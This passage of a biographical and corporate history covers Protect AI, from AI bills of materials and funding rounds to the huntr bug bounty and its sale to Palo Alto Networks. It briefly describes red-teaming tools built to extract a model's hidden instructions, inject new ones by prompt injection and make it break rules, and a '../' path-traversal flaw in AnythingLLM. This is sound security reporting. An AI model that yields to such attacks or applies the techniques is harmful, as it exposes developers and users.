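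Dehghanpisheh doesn't appear to have replied to these objections, which were not aimed at him. His post says the list needs continuous updating, and Protect AI advertised a product that would do this automatically. Updates can keep the list current, but they can't add information that an outside supplier keeps secret.

Moyle raised more practical doubts in the *ISACA Journal*, a magazine for technology auditors and security staff. He noted that even ordinary software bills of materials had caught on slowly outside regulated industries such as medical devices. The Army had also retreated from its plan and was asking contractors for a simpler data sheet. Moyle thought full adoption might be some years away. He still advised companies to ask suppliers about their models, since knowing about a risk is useful even without a formal list.

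Two years later the idea is in use but far from standard. In June 2026 Friedman and Leiserson found that several companies sold tools for producing AI bills of materials, and knew of more than one major contractor that claimed to keep them internally. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically generates an AI bill of materials for model training.

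Governments have moved towards a common format for AI bills of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its recommended contents on 12 May, and the cybersecurity agencies behind them treat AI systems as software, much as Stanley did. The new entries supplement the ordinary software list, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). None of the 48 fields is mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson consider some too vague for companies to fill in consistently. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation that contains much of the same information, but does not require an AI bill of materials as such.

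Two of Trail of Bits' objections still hold. A list of parts can't fully capture how a running system behaves, especially if it uses outside tools and data. Many of the largest commercial developers also treat their training data as a trade secret, so the lists will often have gaps for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record each gap openly as a "known unknown".

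## Growth and sale of Protect AI, and the move to Palo Alto Networks, 2023 to 2026

Dehghanpisheh recommended the AI bill of materials in May 2023. On 26 July, Protect AI raised $35 million to sell a product that produced one, bringing its total funding to $48.5 million. Evolution Equity Partners, a New York firm that invests in cybersecurity, led the round, and the firm's founder, Richard Seewald, joined Protect AI's board. Protect AI planned to spend the money on sales, marketing, research and customer support.

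### AI Radar and the demand for it

The product, AI Radar, automatically compiles an AI bill of materials and updates it as the machine-learning pipeline changes. It keeps time-stamped records that nobody can alter. If someone breaks a company rule, the customer can see what changed, when, and who changed it. In June of that year, Dehghanpisheh had complained that existing tools couldn't show this, though no source connects him with the product's design.

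The TechCrunch article *Protect AI raises $35M to build a suite of AI-defending tools* (Wiggers, 2023) quoted Swanson on the main use of the lists, which is that a customer can search them across all its models to find every pipeline that contains vulnerable software.

Salesforce Ventures, which joined the round, wrote that security chiefs had recently made machine-learning security one of their top three budget priorities. Seven months earlier, Protect AI adviser Dan Plastina had said that scanning machine-learning code was not yet a priority for most security chiefs. Salesforce Ventures cited market research and calls with customers but gave no numbers, and it had just bought a stake in the company.

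Wiggers was more sceptical, writing that there was no evidence of mass attacks on AI models. Swanson answered that attacks would come as banks and hospitals used more AI. At this stage, Protect AI could point to few past incidents and was selling protection mostly against attacks that its customers expected.

In the same article, Wiggers probably confused Dehghanpisheh with his co-founder Ahmed. Wiggers wrote that Dehghanpisheh worked at Oracle and helped launch DataScience.com, but neither of Dehghanpisheh's biographies lists either company. Ahmed worked at both, and the article does not mention him.

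### The huntr bug bounty

In August 2023 Protect AI bought huntr, a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers to report security flaws. Adam Nygate had founded it in 2020 to cover open-source software in general, and Protect AI relaunched it to focus on AI and machine learning. It had more than 10,000 researchers at the time, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Protect AI Acquires huntr and Launches Bug Bounty Platform* (2023), and over 15,000 members by July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks in open-source AI and ML* (2024). Neither figure shows how many were actively looking for flaws.

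Protect AI published huntr's findings in regular reports, after giving each tool's maintainers at least 45 days to fix the problem. The July 2024 report covered 20 critical flaws. One was in AnythingLLM, a program for using language models with one's own documents. Such a program should only open files in certain folders, but an attacker can sometimes reach others by putting "../", which means "go up one folder", in a file name. A huntr researcher found a way around the function AnythingLLM used to clean up file names. An attacker could have used the flaw to read, overwrite or delete the program's database.

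SiliconANGLE said the 20 flaws were in "various large language models", but its examples were all in the software around the models. The examples were also familiar types of flaw, like those in MLflow, and bug bounties are a standard remedy for ordinary software too.

In May 2024 Protect AI launched Sightline, a database of flaws that drew on huntr's research. Customers could check the tools on their AI bill of materials against it, which partly addressed Trail of Bits' complaint about the lack of such a database. A model's own weaknesses, such as the prompts that make it misbehave, are harder to catalogue.

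### From one product to several

By August 2024 Protect AI had five products, up from one a year earlier. It had acquired some of the technology by buying huntr and three small companies: Rebuff, Laiyer AI and SydeLabs.

Suppose a bank downloads a language model and builds a customer-service chatbot on it. Protect AI's four main products would each do a different job:

- **Guardian** scans the model file for malicious code before the bank's staff load it.
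- **Recon** sends the chatbot hostile prompts before launch to find out which ones make it misbehave, a kind of test that security specialists call red teaming.
- **Layer** monitors the chatbot and guards it against attacks while customers are using it.
- **Radar**, formerly AI Radar, keeps the AI bill of materials and checks the system against the bank's security rules.

Recon probably grew out of SydeBox, the red-teaming tool that Protect AI acquired with SydeLabs. According to Protect AI, Ankita Kumari, a co-founder of SydeLabs, said such a tool should try to extract the developer's hidden instructions from a model, insert new ones through prompt injection, and get the model to break its rules.

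Radar was Protect AI's main product in July 2023, but the company's February 2025 summary of its products named only Guardian, Layer and Recon. Boldstart still listed Radar two months later, so Protect AI may not have dropped it. Still, the AI bill of materials, the idea Dehghanpisheh had promoted most, seems to have become a smaller part of what the company sold.

### The $60 million round

On 1 August 2024 Protect AI announced another $60 million in funding, which brought its total to $108.5 million. Evolution Equity Partners again led the round, and Samsung was among the new investors. Boldstart also lists In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, as a backer, but In-Q-Tel doesn't appear in Protect AI's own announcements.

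Bloomberg's *Samsung Joins Funding for AI Security Startup Valued at $400 Million* (2024) reported the valuation. Investors valued the company at $400 million before the $60 million investment, and therefore at $460 million after it. Press reports and investors use both figures for the same deal. At that price, $60 million buys about 13% of the company.

Protect AI employed 75 people by then, up from 25 in July 2023, and planned to hire another 50 by the end of the year. This was growth of 200%, not the 300% the company claimed in its announcement. The company said its customers included national security organisations and Fortune 500 companies, but did not name them or disclose its revenue.

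GeekWire's story on the round included a photo of the three founders, with a caption that named Dehghanpisheh as president. This is the latest dated source for that title. Both funding announcements quoted Swanson and the investors but not Dehghanpisheh, so his part in raising the money is unknown. His documented work in these years is mostly his writing, podcast and talks.

Swanson told Bloomberg that public companies had asked about buying Protect AI, but that the startup had no plans to sell. Protect AI agreed to a sale less than nine months later.

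### A new head of sales

On 20 February 2025 Protect AI (2025) announced that Ralph Pisani had joined as chief revenue officer to lead its go-to-market work worldwide. Pisani had been president of the security software company Exabeam and had run sales at two others, Imperva and CipherTrust. Protect AI wanted him to build up its sales organisation as it grew out of the startup stage.

As chief revenue officer, Pisani could have taken over some of Dehghanpisheh's duties, which had seemed mainly commercial. But the announcement doesn't mention Dehghanpisheh, and no other source shows whether his title or duties changed. He might have stayed on as president with Pisani reporting to him, or moved to other work. Dehghanpisheh spoke for the company when it announced new executives in June 2023, while Swanson, the chief executive, did so this time. That is weak evidence of a change, since a chief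 executive would often introduce a chief revenue officer.

### The sale and its price

On 28 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company best known for its firewalls, announced that it had agreed to buy Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The founders and employees were expected to join Palo Alto Networks, according to Digitalisation World's *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Protect AI*, and the deal still needed regulators' approval. It closed on 22 July.

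The companies did not announce a price. Earlier in April, the Israeli newspaper Globes had put it at $650 million to $700 million, according to its later article *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI*. GeekWire's sources put it at more than $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025). On the day of the announcement, boldstart called the price "undisclosed" in its text but wrote "$700M+" in its headline.

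Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, according to its annual report for the year to July 2025. Nearly all of this was cash. The rest was replacement awards, which are shares in the buyer that employees receive in exchange for their stakes in the acquired company. Accountants count these awards as part of the price only to the extent that employees had earned them before the sale.

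| Part of the deal | Millions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Cash | 607.4 |
| Replacement awards for work before the sale | 27.1 |
| **Purchase price** | **634.5** |
| Replacement awards for work after the sale | 79.4 |
| **Price plus all awards** | **713.9** |

The larger total may explain boldstart's headline, but boldstart did not explain its figure and could have taken it from press estimates. The $634.5 million is the better figure for the price, because the remaining awards pay employees for staying on. That price is about 38% more than the company's valuation a year earlier.

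In the same report, Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and its cash at $50.5 million. It recorded $515.8 million, about 81% of the price, as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a specific asset. Palo Alto Networks attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the benefits it expected from adding the technology to its own products.

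Palo Alto Networks gave no separate value to Protect AI's customer relationships. When it bought part of IBM's security business the year before, it valued the customer relationships alone at $464 million. The Protect AI figures were preliminary, but they suggest that Palo Alto Networks wanted the team and the technology much more than the existing sales.

### Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing AI systems, on the day it announced the purchase. Protect AI's technology and staff were to be a "cornerstone" of the platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*.

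By October 2025 Palo Alto Networks was selling Prisma AIRS with five functions, four of which served the same purposes as Protect AI's products. AI Model Security corresponds to Guardian, AI Red Teaming to Recon, AI Runtime Security to Layer, and AI Posture Management to Radar, though this doesn't show how much of Protect AI's code each function uses. The fifth, AI Agent Security, protects AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which Protect AI had also begun to work on. The platform has since grown through other purchases, including Portkey, whose software monitors and controls AI agents and whose acquisition was completed in May 2026 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

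This outcome fits both sides of the 2024 podcast discussion. Companies did want specialised tools for AI, as Dehghanpisheh had argued, but a general security vendor ended up selling them alongside its firewalls. Seewald had said in 2023 that none of the largest cybersecurity vendors offered a solution to the problem, and two years later one of them, Palo Alto Networks, bought Protect AI's.

The Huntr bug bounty is moving from paying researchers who find flaws in open-source software to running competitions in which they try to break AI systems. The aim is to improve the defences in Prisma AIRS. Maintainers of open-source tools may therefore lose a source of free security testing. Nygate now works on threat research at Palo Alto Networks, according to the company's *Adam Nygate*.

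### Dehghanpisheh at Palo Alto Networks

Dehghanpisheh moved to Palo Alto Networks after the sale. In March 2026, 4YFN gave his title as "GTM Leader for AI Security" and said he headed the go-to-market (GTM) team. Swanson joined as vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, according to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*.

Selling AI security at Palo Alto Networks is a different job from selling it at Protect AI, where the founders had set out to make the first sales themselves. Palo Alto Networks had revenue of $9.2 billion in its 2025 financial year and customers in more than 180 countries. It mostly sells to distributors, who sell to resellers, who sell to the final customer. A go-to-market team there has to persuade these partners and the company's own sales staff to offer a new product alongside many established ones.

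A second executive, Hoseb Dermanillian, has a very similar job description. He "leads AI Security go-to-market strategy" and drives worldwide sales of Prisma AIRS, having previously built up the AI business of the data-storage company NetApp, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Hoseb Dermanillian*, an undated page online in July 2026. His title is regional vice president, which is hard to reconcile with worldwide responsibility.

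The two may share the work, with one setting strategy and the other running the team, or one may have succeeded the other. Neither man's page mentions the other. Dermanillian's page is undated and could describe the same period as Dehghanpisheh's, so it is not evidence that Dehghanpisheh has left or changed jobs. Dehghanpisheh's exact role as of December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Protect AI won a Global InfoSec Award from Cyber Defense Magazine in 2025, and its chief technology officer won a separate prize for product leadership. Dehghanpisheh has no known individual awards.
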